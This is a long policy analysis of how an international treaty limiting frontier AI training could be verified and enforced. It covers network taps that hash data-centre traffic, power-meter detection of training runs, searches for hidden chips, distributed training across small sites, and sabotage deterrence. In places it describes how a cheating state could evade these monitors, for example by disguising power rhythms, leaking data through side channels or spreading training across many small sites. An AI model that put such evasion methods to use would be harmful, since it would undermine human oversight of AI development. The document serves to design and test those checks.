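If breakout is too fast to detect and respond to in time, governments can slow it down. The options differ greatly in cost, and some work only against certain kinds of cheating.

| Measure | How it lengthens breakout | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the training limit | Keeps new permitted models further from danger | People lose useful models; existing chips remain |
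| Remove chips | Slows training and experiments | Owners lose hardware and the services it provides |
| Close chip factories | Prevents quick replacement | Affects industries beyond AI |
| Restrict research | Slows the fall in computation needed | Limits science and is hard to check |
| Delete models | Takes away part of the head start | Hidden copies and open-weight models survive |

Lowering the training limit needs no new equipment, but does little about a government that leaves the treaty with all its chips. Removing chips helps in both cases. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would have cost around $600 billion, so destroying nine tenths of them would scrap well over $500 billion of hardware. If the AI Futures Project is right, that cut would also make a year of research take about six years, while removing only around 60 percent of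 the chips would make it take two.

Chip factories are a narrower target. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on a single German supplier for the optics. Checking that those machines had stopped would be far easier than checking a ban on research. But the factories that use them also make chips for phones and other computers, so the harm would spread well beyond AI companies. Existing AI chips would also keep working for years.

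Deleting AI models is easy, but nobody can prove that a government has erased every copy of a file. If one side deletes its best models and the other secretly keeps its own, the treaty gives the cheater a lead it didn't have before. Research restrictions have a similar problem, because they bind the countries that obey them and may leave a secret laboratory as the only one still making progress.

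Plan A instead lets the number of chips in monitored data centres grow. Progress from adding chips leaves a secret project further behind than progress from new algorithms, because algorithms can leak to the project and chips in a monitored building can't. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the deal collapsed. To prevent this, the plan would put each country's new data centres where its rival could seize them, so that the owner would destroy the chips before they were seized. If this worked, open breakout would be slow as well, but if it failed, the growth in chips would have made open breakout much faster.

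All these measures are a partial return to prevention, because they remove some of the means to cheat, as the limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium did. They only have to slow cheating enough to give inspectors and governments time to act.

But scarcity makes hidden chips more useful to a cheater. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, 100,000 hidden ones are 0.05 percent of the total and probably useless for overtaking anyone. If a treaty left only 500,000 in the open, the same hidden chips would equal a fifth of that number. Their owner would still need years to complete a forbidden project, but nobody else would be advancing. A treaty that removed most of the world's chips would therefore also require a better search for hidden ones.

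## How soon would a violation be noticed?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 chips and nine and a half months on 10,000. The other parties have that long, plus the time the violator takes for preparation and refinement, to notice the violation and respond. How quickly they notice depends mostly on where the work happens. At a declared site the verifier can install equipment and test records, but at an undeclared site somebody first has to find the building or notice that chips are missing.

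### A monitoring system for declared sites

Cankaya describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. The design is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole system. The verifier wants to know what the chips did, while the prover wants to keep its models and its customers' data secret, so the system has to establish facts about data that the verifier never sees.

It does this with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and it works like a fingerprint. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The system has seven steps:

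1. Guards, cameras and enclosures make sure that a group of servers can exchange data with the outside world only through known cables.
2. A network tap, a simple device on each cable, copies all the traffic, including users' questions, the model's answers and any files.
3. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover gets an identical copy of what the tap sends, so it can check that nothing else is leaking out.
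4. The prover keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a register of what each stretch of it was.
5. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The prover has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre, which has only a few controlled links to the outside.
6. Three groups of computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation that the register describes, and judge whether the rules allowed it. The prover trusts one group, the verifier another and a third party the last.
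7. If the three agree, the verifier learns that the sample passed, or which hashes belong to suspicious data.

Because the prover hands over the hashes first, it can't rewrite records once it knows which ones the verifier wants. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the prover fails the check outright. If the re-run produces a different result, the register may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned, and the parties have to investigate.

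The re-run has to match the original exactly, or a cheat could hide data in the small differences. An exact match is hard to get because AI chips round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them. Cankaya has shown with a small model that software can reproduce the rounding if the prover records a few facts, such as how many requests the chips handled at once.

Traffic records can't expose a computation that sends nothing out. Cankaya would compare the work in the records with the work the chips could have done, a check similar to the chip-hour accounts that Scher and Thiergart propose. The verifier could also make the servers fill their memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it back, which would leave no room for a hidden model. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for its disks.

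Training is harder to monitor than answering questions. A few hundred chips can answer questions on their own, so a verifier can capture everything that matters by tapping the cables that connect them to the outside. A large training run needs many more chips in constant contact. The verifier would have to enclose the whole cluster or tap the very fast cables inside it, and engineers don't yet know whether they can tap those cables at a reasonable cost. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes enclosing the cluster, with a single monitored gateway between the data centre and the outside world.

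### How many records the verifier has to check

If the verifier checks a share *f* of all records at random, and *k* of the records are forbidden, the chance of picking at least one forbidden record is

*1 − (1 − f)^k*

| Forbidden records | Verifier checks 0.1% | Verifier checks 1% | Verifier checks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

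A random sample of 1 percent of the records has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of 300 forbidden records. If 1 percent of the records are forbidden, a random sample of 300 also has a 95 percent chance of including one, whether the data centre has a hundred thousand records or ten billion, so inspectors don't need to check more records as data centres grow.

Checking a small sample is enough only for violations that make up a fixed share of the work. Cankaya considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day, and a future version of the system that replaces the sealed computers with zero-knowledge proofs. These let the prover show mathematically that a computation was as claimed without revealing the data. They are slow, but 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a fairly small model. If no check failed that day, the verifier could be 95 percent confident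 that at most 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. That could still be almost 5 million forbidden requests a day.

The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every forbidden record it checks. It is easy to check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation served a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya would leave that decision to AI inspectors, which a cheater could try to fool. If they recognise only half of the forbidden records, the verifier has to check twice as many records.

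### From a forbidden job to a warning

Recording the traffic adds almost no delay. The wait comes from the interval between samples, re-running the work (which may be much slower than the original if software has to imitate the chips), and ruling out a malfunction. No one has timed these steps together, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose a forbidden run starts the day after a monthly audit and leaves ten forbidden records a day. By the next audit there are 300, and a verifier who checks 1 percent of records will probably pick at least one. Re-running it and ruling out a fault takes another two weeks, so the verifier gets its warning 44 days after the run started. A run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips would still have eight months to go, but on 100,000 chips it would have finished two weeks earlier. Daily audits would cut the average wait for a warning to about 24 days. That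 is just before the faster run ends, so a response that takes months would still come far too late.

By then the owner may also have copied the finished model. Daley writes that a system that detects the run only at that point provides "information, not a warning". Late discovery can still lead to punishment, but the violator keeps what it gained.

Cankaya counts retrospective checking as an advantage because the verifier can re-examine old records with better software, and a cheater can't know what that software will find. This makes eventual exposure more likely, which may deter a government that fears exposure itself, but it doesn't make detection timely. To catch violations in time, Daley wants the equipment to report while training is under way, with a fast procedure for following up suspicions.

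### Watching the power supply

A power meter can reveal a training run much sooner than an audit can. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this rhythm, while answering users' questions produces a more irregular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested software that tracks the rhythm even as it drifts. The software needs only a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second.

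When the operator made no attempt to hide, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows without a main training run. The researchers tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and only one often defeated the software. In its strongest form, it hid 73 percent of five-minute windows. The software still flagged 44 percent of these runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Almost all the rest would have gone undetected no matter how long the meter ran.

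In a small experiment, training a model to the same standard took 93 percent more computation with the disguise than without it. If the same held at full scale, the month-long run on 100,000 chips would take almost two months, so hiding from the meter would give the verifier more time to detect the run.

These figures are unusually precise for AI verification, but they come from simulated power data. Real measurements from whole data centres are mostly secret, and the researchers had to invent their own model of how power varies when a data centre answers questions. The meter also detects a rhythm in power use, and some lawful work has a similar rhythm. Where a treaty permits some training, the rhythm alone can't show whether a run is too large. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) addresses this problem by calculating an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power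 record allows.

### Tamper-proof chips or tamper-evident monitors

A treaty meant to prevent violations needs tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work. These chips might limit which other chips they connect to and stop working unless they receive a new licence every few weeks.

Such features would be slow to deploy and hard to trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that chips with new features would need several years to become a meaningful part of the world's supply. Rivals would also have to believe that the chips contained nothing else, and nobody can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control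 researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

A system meant to detect cheating can be designed differently. In Cankaya's system, each side uses its own processors and compares the results, so neither has to trust the other's chips. The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect. One is a splitter, which copies a light signal. It is made of two glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. To cheat unnoticed, the prover would have to take control of the monitors and make them produce convincing hashes, because a monitor that stops sending hashes is itself a warning. Harack and colleagues think equipment outside the chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install.

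The equipment still has to be tamper-evident, and seals alone can't guarantee that against a major power. Cankaya doubts anyone will solve this soon, so the system also depends on cameras, guards from different backgrounds who watch one another, and surprise inspections of random parts. Nobody has worked out how to install the equipment securely, how to power it, or how an alarm would reliably reach the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tamper-proof server enclosures among what engineers still have to develop for monitoring with power meters and similar sensors.

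A prover might also send data past the taps by radio or along the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that the parties can tolerate small leaks, which makes protection much cheaper. At 5,000 bits a second, moving a mid-sized model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years. The prover's secrets need stricter protection, since even a few leaked bits could matter to a spy.

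If a government expels the inspectors, tamper-evident equipment can't stop the chips from running, but tamper-proof chips that needed a new licence every month would stop running within a month.

### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Mauricio Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. The first three are technical, and the last three depend on people.

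| Layer | Main weakness | Basis for judging how well it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Rivals may not trust the suppliers | Judgement |
| Network taps | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Sampling formula; no full trial |
| Power meters and other sensors | Analysis needs separate trusted computers | Simulated rates and delays |
| Whistleblower programmes | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty | Judgement |
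| Interviews with staff | Depends on how well people lie | Judgement |
| National intelligence | Hard for other countries to check | Past nuclear cases |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, together they would miss only one in eight. But the layers may fail together, because a government that confines a secret to a small, loyal team makes whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all less useful.

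Harack and colleagues are more cautious about the layers that depend on people. They think a treaty could set up these layers quickly and run them alongside other checks, but consider them too unreliable to verify an agreement alone. This seems the safer assumption, because no one has measured how often such methods work against a government that controls its own staff. It is also worrying, because people may have to reveal a hidden building before taps and power meters can monitor it.

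### Finding a hidden data centre

The best evidence on satellite images comes from a classifier described in *How to Catch a GPU*. The classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones.

Cooling explains much of the difference. A building of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 chips, but they need large cooling equipment that is rare on buildings of that size in the United States. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooler found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

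Electricity records have the same weakness. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use power around the clock. Below that size, there are too many candidates to investigate.

The satellite result comes from one study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a determined government might hide 10,000 chips or even, with difficulty, 100,000. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but they don't publish their success rates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers.

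Satellite images are still useful for checking what governments and companies declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of two large sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates. The announcements didn't always match the images, so official construction dates are a poor basis for estimating when a site could start operating.

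Counting chips may give an earlier warning than looking for buildings. If inspectors recount the chips at every declared site every three months, they will notice a theft after six weeks on average and three months at most, even if they don't know where the chips went. If a run on 10,000 chips needs nine and a half months, this leaves at least six months for the search and the response. The run on 100,000 chips could be over before the recount, unless the cheat needed a few months to move and install so many chips.

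Recounting works only for chips that inspectors have counted before. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the sites it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. Investigators could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but around a million might stay unaccounted for. That is a very loose upper limit on how many chips a government could hide before a treaty began. The AI Futures Project's estimate for China in Plan A is of the same order of magnitude.

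New chips are much easier to track than old ones. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If the parties track every new chip from the factory, hidden stocks can't grow much after the treaty starts. Inspectors would then have one large search to do at the beginning, for old chips, which would gradually wear out.

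### Training spread over many small sites

A cheater could also use distributed training, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites occasionally combine their results over the internet. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated this with every site below the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty. The simulations found that runs well above the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP were feasible over ordinary internet connections, although costs rise steeply for the largest models.

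The result depends on extrapolation, because the largest published run of this type used roughly a hundredth of the computation of some runs that Rahman considers feasible. The general conclusion is probably still sound, because the draft's limit is well within the range that researchers have nearly reached.

MIRI has responded by changing the draft to also require registration of any group of chips with more memory than 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could hold a large model while staying under a limit on speed alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary from April, says the change nearly doubles the cost of cheating. The full paper, published in May, puts the increase at about 50 percent for a 10^25 FLOP model. Both say cheating would require about five times as many sites, which may matter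 more than the money, since each site needs equipment and visits from technicians.

Rahman rates several ways of catching such a network:

| Method | Against a private group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limit on memory | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

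These ratings are judgements and are not based on a detection rate or delay. The April summary says that the methods together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. The May paper is more guarded, saying that no single method would stop a determined state but that a combination would make discovery possible again. The ratings for states support the May paper's view.

Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty a secret run could last up to two years, which would give the verifier more time to detect it. To shorten the time it has to stay hidden, a cheater would need more sites and staff.

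The parties could also lower the limit on unregistered chips, but *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Inspectors would have to visit more small businesses and laboratories, most of which would have done nothing wrong.

### Insiders, inspectors and spies

The sampling formula can also be used to estimate roughly how likely a whistleblower is to report a violation. If 200 people know about a project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent. It falls to 18 percent if only 20 people know, or if 200 know but fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent. Nobody knows how likely each person is to report a secret state project, so the overall chance could be almost anything.

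Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Rahman points out that a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. A bill that has passed the US Senate would reward people who report smuggled AI chips, but an engineer at a secret laboratory abroad would also need a safe way out. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, though governments could abuse the detectors.

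*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including ways to find secret projects. It ranks them by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks, which is probably the most anyone can do without trials.

Short-notice inspections have a longer history, but governments don't always ask for them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of 33 arms control treaties by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, notes that countries tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. It suggests that unusual data, such as a jump in power use, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation first. For routine checks, it favours continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup.

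Past nuclear cases provide some evidence of how long intelligence agencies take to detect violations. They found Syria's reactor after roughly six years and exposed Libya's programme after eight. Those delays were tolerable because building a bomb took longer. A hidden AI project that needed ten years might give agencies enough time, but they would have to be much faster to catch one that needed nine months.

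### The price of access

Governments could shorten detection time today by letting inspectors into more places. They hesitate because inspectors may learn about more than treaty compliance.

A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's military weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a war. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who offer this tradeoff as a reason why arms control is so rare. The problem is worst when satellites can't verify compliance and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

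Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. Biology is hard to monitor because the same tank can brew beer, make vaccines or grow a biological weapon. An AI data centre is somewhere in between, since it is large and uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. Someone checking for a forbidden run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

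Daley argues that better technology can make agreement harder, even though it could let verifiers learn more while seeing less. Software that finds a forbidden run in power readings can also reveal, for example, how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable its chips are. The inspected government has to consider what its rival could infer from the same data in ten years, with better AI. It therefore offers less data, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand extra access.

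Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. The inspectors could check for banned missiles at the gate without learning everything that happened inside.

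Whether better monitoring helps or hurts therefore depends on whether the parties can separate evidence of compliance from secrets. Daley calls this filterability and thinks it is still unproven against a hostile state. Cankaya's system attempts it by normally giving the verifier only hashes and a pass or fail, and the confidential data never leaves the prover's building. But the prover has to keep old data, or be able to reproduce it, so that future software can examine it, which a government worried about such software would dislike. A power meter is simpler to install, but it gives the verifier a continuous record of activity.

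Governments can also protect secrets by delaying the checks. Harack and colleagues list the delay between an activity and its verification as one of the choices negotiators will face. A military laboratory might let a rival's computers re-run work from a year ago but not its most recent work. Every month of delay uses up a month of breakout time, so a delay long enough to make the treaty acceptable could also make its warnings come too late to act on.

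## What happens after a violation is found?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "After detection—what?" Most of the debate about the proposed nuclear test ban was then about how to detect a secret test, which Iklé thought was only half the problem. Ikle (1960) had argued in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction of others.

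Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. He thought sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. The injured country could also restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty. If the Soviet Union tested a bomb in secret, for example, the United States could start testing again. But Iklé argued that the Soviet Union would then be no worse off than if it had never signed, and would gain if nobody noticed. He thought a harsher punishment would deter better, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk an arms race.

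Brad Roberts (2001), an American defence analyst, returned to the question forty years later in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* By then governments had many more tools, including specialised treaty organisations and international sanctions. Sanctions may have worked on North Korea, since the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to bring its leaders to a deal. But Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. Countries had little interest in punishing violations that did not threaten them. For example, Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea, and East Asian states did little about Iraq.

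### Fault or fraud

Before governments can respond, they have to decide whether anyone cheated. Suppose a verifier makes 1,000 checks a year, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. An honest party will set off at least one alarm in a year with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. If the verifier started with a 5 percent suspicion of cheating, and a cheat would always set off an alarm, the suspicion after a year with at least one alarm is

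*0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.63) = 7.7 percent*

If cheating would set off an alarm 90 percent of the time, the chance that an alarm means a party has cheated is 7.0 percent. An alarm barely raises suspicion because most years without cheating have one too. A government that retaliated after every alarm would punish an innocent party more than nine times in ten.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, lists innocent reasons why re-running a computation might give a different result. The prover may not have saved the random numbers used, or the model may handle a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it. Better record-keeping can fix both. Hardware errors are rarer. Studies cited in the paper found at most one to thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. Even at the higher rate, 100,000 chips would have about 26 errors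 a year, and a verifier who sampled 1 percent of the work would probably see none.

Repeating a failed check helps identify false alarms caused by chance, but a mistake in the prover's records would cause the same failure again. If all false alarms are due to chance, an honest party will fail the same check twice in only about one year in a thousand, and a double failure raises the suspicion of cheating from 5 percent to 98 percent. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause, such as a mistake in the records, an honest party will have a double failure in nearly 10 percent of years. A double failure then raises the suspicion to only 36 percent, and somebody has to find its cause.

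The verifier's initial suspicion also matters. A rival that first put the chance of cheating at 50 percent would now put it at 91 percent. Two governments could therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about whether to ask for an explanation or prepare sanctions.

### From an alarm to a finding

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask the prover for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the answer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, the verifier can investigate the suspicious site or team more closely by taking more samples and interviewing more staff. These checks take up the prover's time, which gives it a reason to keep good records. After that, the tests could reveal more than a pass or fail. More people could also look at the prover's data, starting with its own employees, and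 the verifier might eventually read its code.

A cheat may refuse one of these steps. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that refusal indicates a violation, and an AI treaty could also make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, the prover could stall until it finished its project. However, an honest military laboratory might also refuse because it wants to protect its secrets, so the treaty would need to offer less revealing tests first.

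In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its declared data centres during the investigation. This helps with the timing condition, because a stopped project gets no closer to completion while governments argue. It would not stop work at an undeclared site, however, and an honest party that had one false alarm a year and switched everything off for two weeks would lose about 4 percent of its computing time. Switching off only the suspicious servers would reduce that loss considerably.

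A government might also commit a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to each incident with part of a penalty, or with some probability of the full penalty, so that a government that repeats such incidents can expect to be punished. This would sometimes punish an honest party, so the penalty for a single incident would have to be mild.

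*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, sets deadlines for handling a suspected violation. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this part, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Once the Council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

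Inspectors could arrive about six days after a complaint if the Council decided immediately, but the draft sets no deadline for that decision or for the Council's final ruling. Suppose a monthly audit and follow-up checks produce a warning 44 days into a forbidden run on 10,000 chips, and the complaint, inspection and ruling take another two months. The run would still have about six months left, which is enough time to stop it by switching off the chips but might not be enough for sanctions to stop it.

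### Possible responses and how long they take

The first option is to do nothing. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (NIPP, 2021), a study by an American think tank, covers four violations, from Germany's breach of the Treaty of Versailles to North Korea's nuclear programme. For each, it examines whether governments considered responses ranging from inaction and accommodation to sanctions and military force, and how the violator tried to counter them. The table's estimates for an AI treaty are rough because no government has yet enforced one.

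| Response | Time before it affects the project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | About a week at best | Establishes facts but stops nothing |
| Withholding keys or licences | Hours to a month | Works only on chips with secure locks |
| Cutting off new chips | Months to years | Existing chips keep working |
| Economic sanctions | Months to years | Also hurt the countries that impose them |
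| Resuming one's own development | Days to a year | Restarts the race |
| Sabotage | Days to months | May only delay the project |
| Military strikes | Days to months | Could start a war |

The quickest responses would need equipment installed beforehand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips need to run, or having chips shut themselves down when they pass a computing limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a version in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. A government planning to cheat would presumably hide chips that lacked these controls. To prevent abuse, Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of the controls, and that approval could take time.

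A ban on selling chips to the violator works more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a powerful state could interrupt the fragile supply of advanced AI hardware for months or even years. That would hurt a project that still needed chips, but a project that already had enough could finish anyway.

Gan assumes that a country that discovers a violation will respond by resuming its own development, which is close to the restorative measure that Iklé thought a weak deterrent. The threat of this response works in Gan's example only because both countries prefer a pause to a race, so the cheater loses something when the race resumes. It would not deter a government that signed reluctantly and would rather race, because that government would lose nothing.

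How fast a country can resume training depends on what it gave up. If its chips are still running permitted work, it could probably switch them back within days. If the treaty put locks on the chips, the violator may have an advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a cheat who has already secretly learned to bypass the locks can build a lead while the other side works out how to unlock its own chips. If the treaty removed the data centres, the country would have to rebuild them. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Removing chips lengthens breakout time, but also the response time of governments that plan to respond by racing.

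### What the United States and China could credibly threaten

Most of these measures work better against a small country than against a great power. Finke assumes that the great powers in a treaty would face only minor material consequences for breaking it and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. An appeal to the UN Security Council would achieve little, since both the United States and China can veto its decisions. Under MIRI's draft, each could also block an inspection of its own territory, because both are initial members of the Executive Council, which must approve challenge inspections by consensus. Blocking an inspection would probably make the other country suspicious, but it would still have no inspectors at the site.

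Cutting off chips would hurt a Chinese project less than it once would have, because the United States already restricts sales and China has begun to make some notable AI chips itself. Broader sanctions would hurt both economies, and Iklé's doubt that governments can sustain them seems especially relevant to two countries that trade so much with each other.

A threat to resume development is more credible, because a government can do it alone and would probably want to. But the threat works better against China than against the United States, because American models are about seven months ahead by Finke's estimate. If the United States caught China cheating early, it could resume while still ahead, whereas China would have to respond to American cheating from behind, with the gap already growing. The American advantage also depends on China having fewer chips. In Gan's model, a follower with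 as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Under MIRI's draft, if the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, order a country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. A country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may also take such action without waiting for the Council. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

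MIRI's researchers included this because they think clear consequences deter better and written rules might limit abuse. It could plausibly work against a country without nuclear weapons. Between the United States and China, the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, especially if the country under attack denies that it cheated. Brad Roberts was more hopeful in 2001, partly because the worst violators by then were isolated states and no longer rivals of equal strength. A US-China treaty would bring back the problem Iklé faced, that the likely cheater is too powerful to attack safely.

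### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think governments will threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable its project first. No country would try, because each would expect this response. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

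Governments that have sabotage ready could respond very quickly, but they still have to know when to use it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they cannot observe each other's progress well enough. They can watch chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, and DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in bursts and at many different laboratories. More spying might not help, because spies who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival may respond by spreading false information.

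Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and attack a project that didn't exist, or that it might miss a real breakthrough. If each side believes the other may strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the trigger for sabotage is unclear. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AIs are doing AI research without human help, but AI may take over research gradually, with no single step that clearly calls for sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular because governments would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

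MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers monitor a model closely during training and could go back to an earlier saved copy if something went wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the two sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. A delay could still help a treaty by lengthening breakout time and letting slower measures take effect.

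*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that MAIM requires each side to be able to see the other's projects and sabotage them. Neither ability is guaranteed to last. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), developers may become so good at resisting covert sabotage and cyberattacks that only the threat of missiles remains, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least adds communication, agreed steps of escalation and eventually verification. They say most projections have fully automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that the trigger for acting doesn't have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure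 would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because the threat is to disable the AI project, and a government can fear losing its project without knowing who would destroy it.

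Hendrycks and Khoja have more trouble with an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. A country whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by giving the project up, so it might as well try, as in Iklé's "tails we're even." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project, and that doing so would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger reaction. But that reaction would have to be a punishment, such as an attack on something other than the project, and the risk of war makes such threats between nuclear powers hard to believe.

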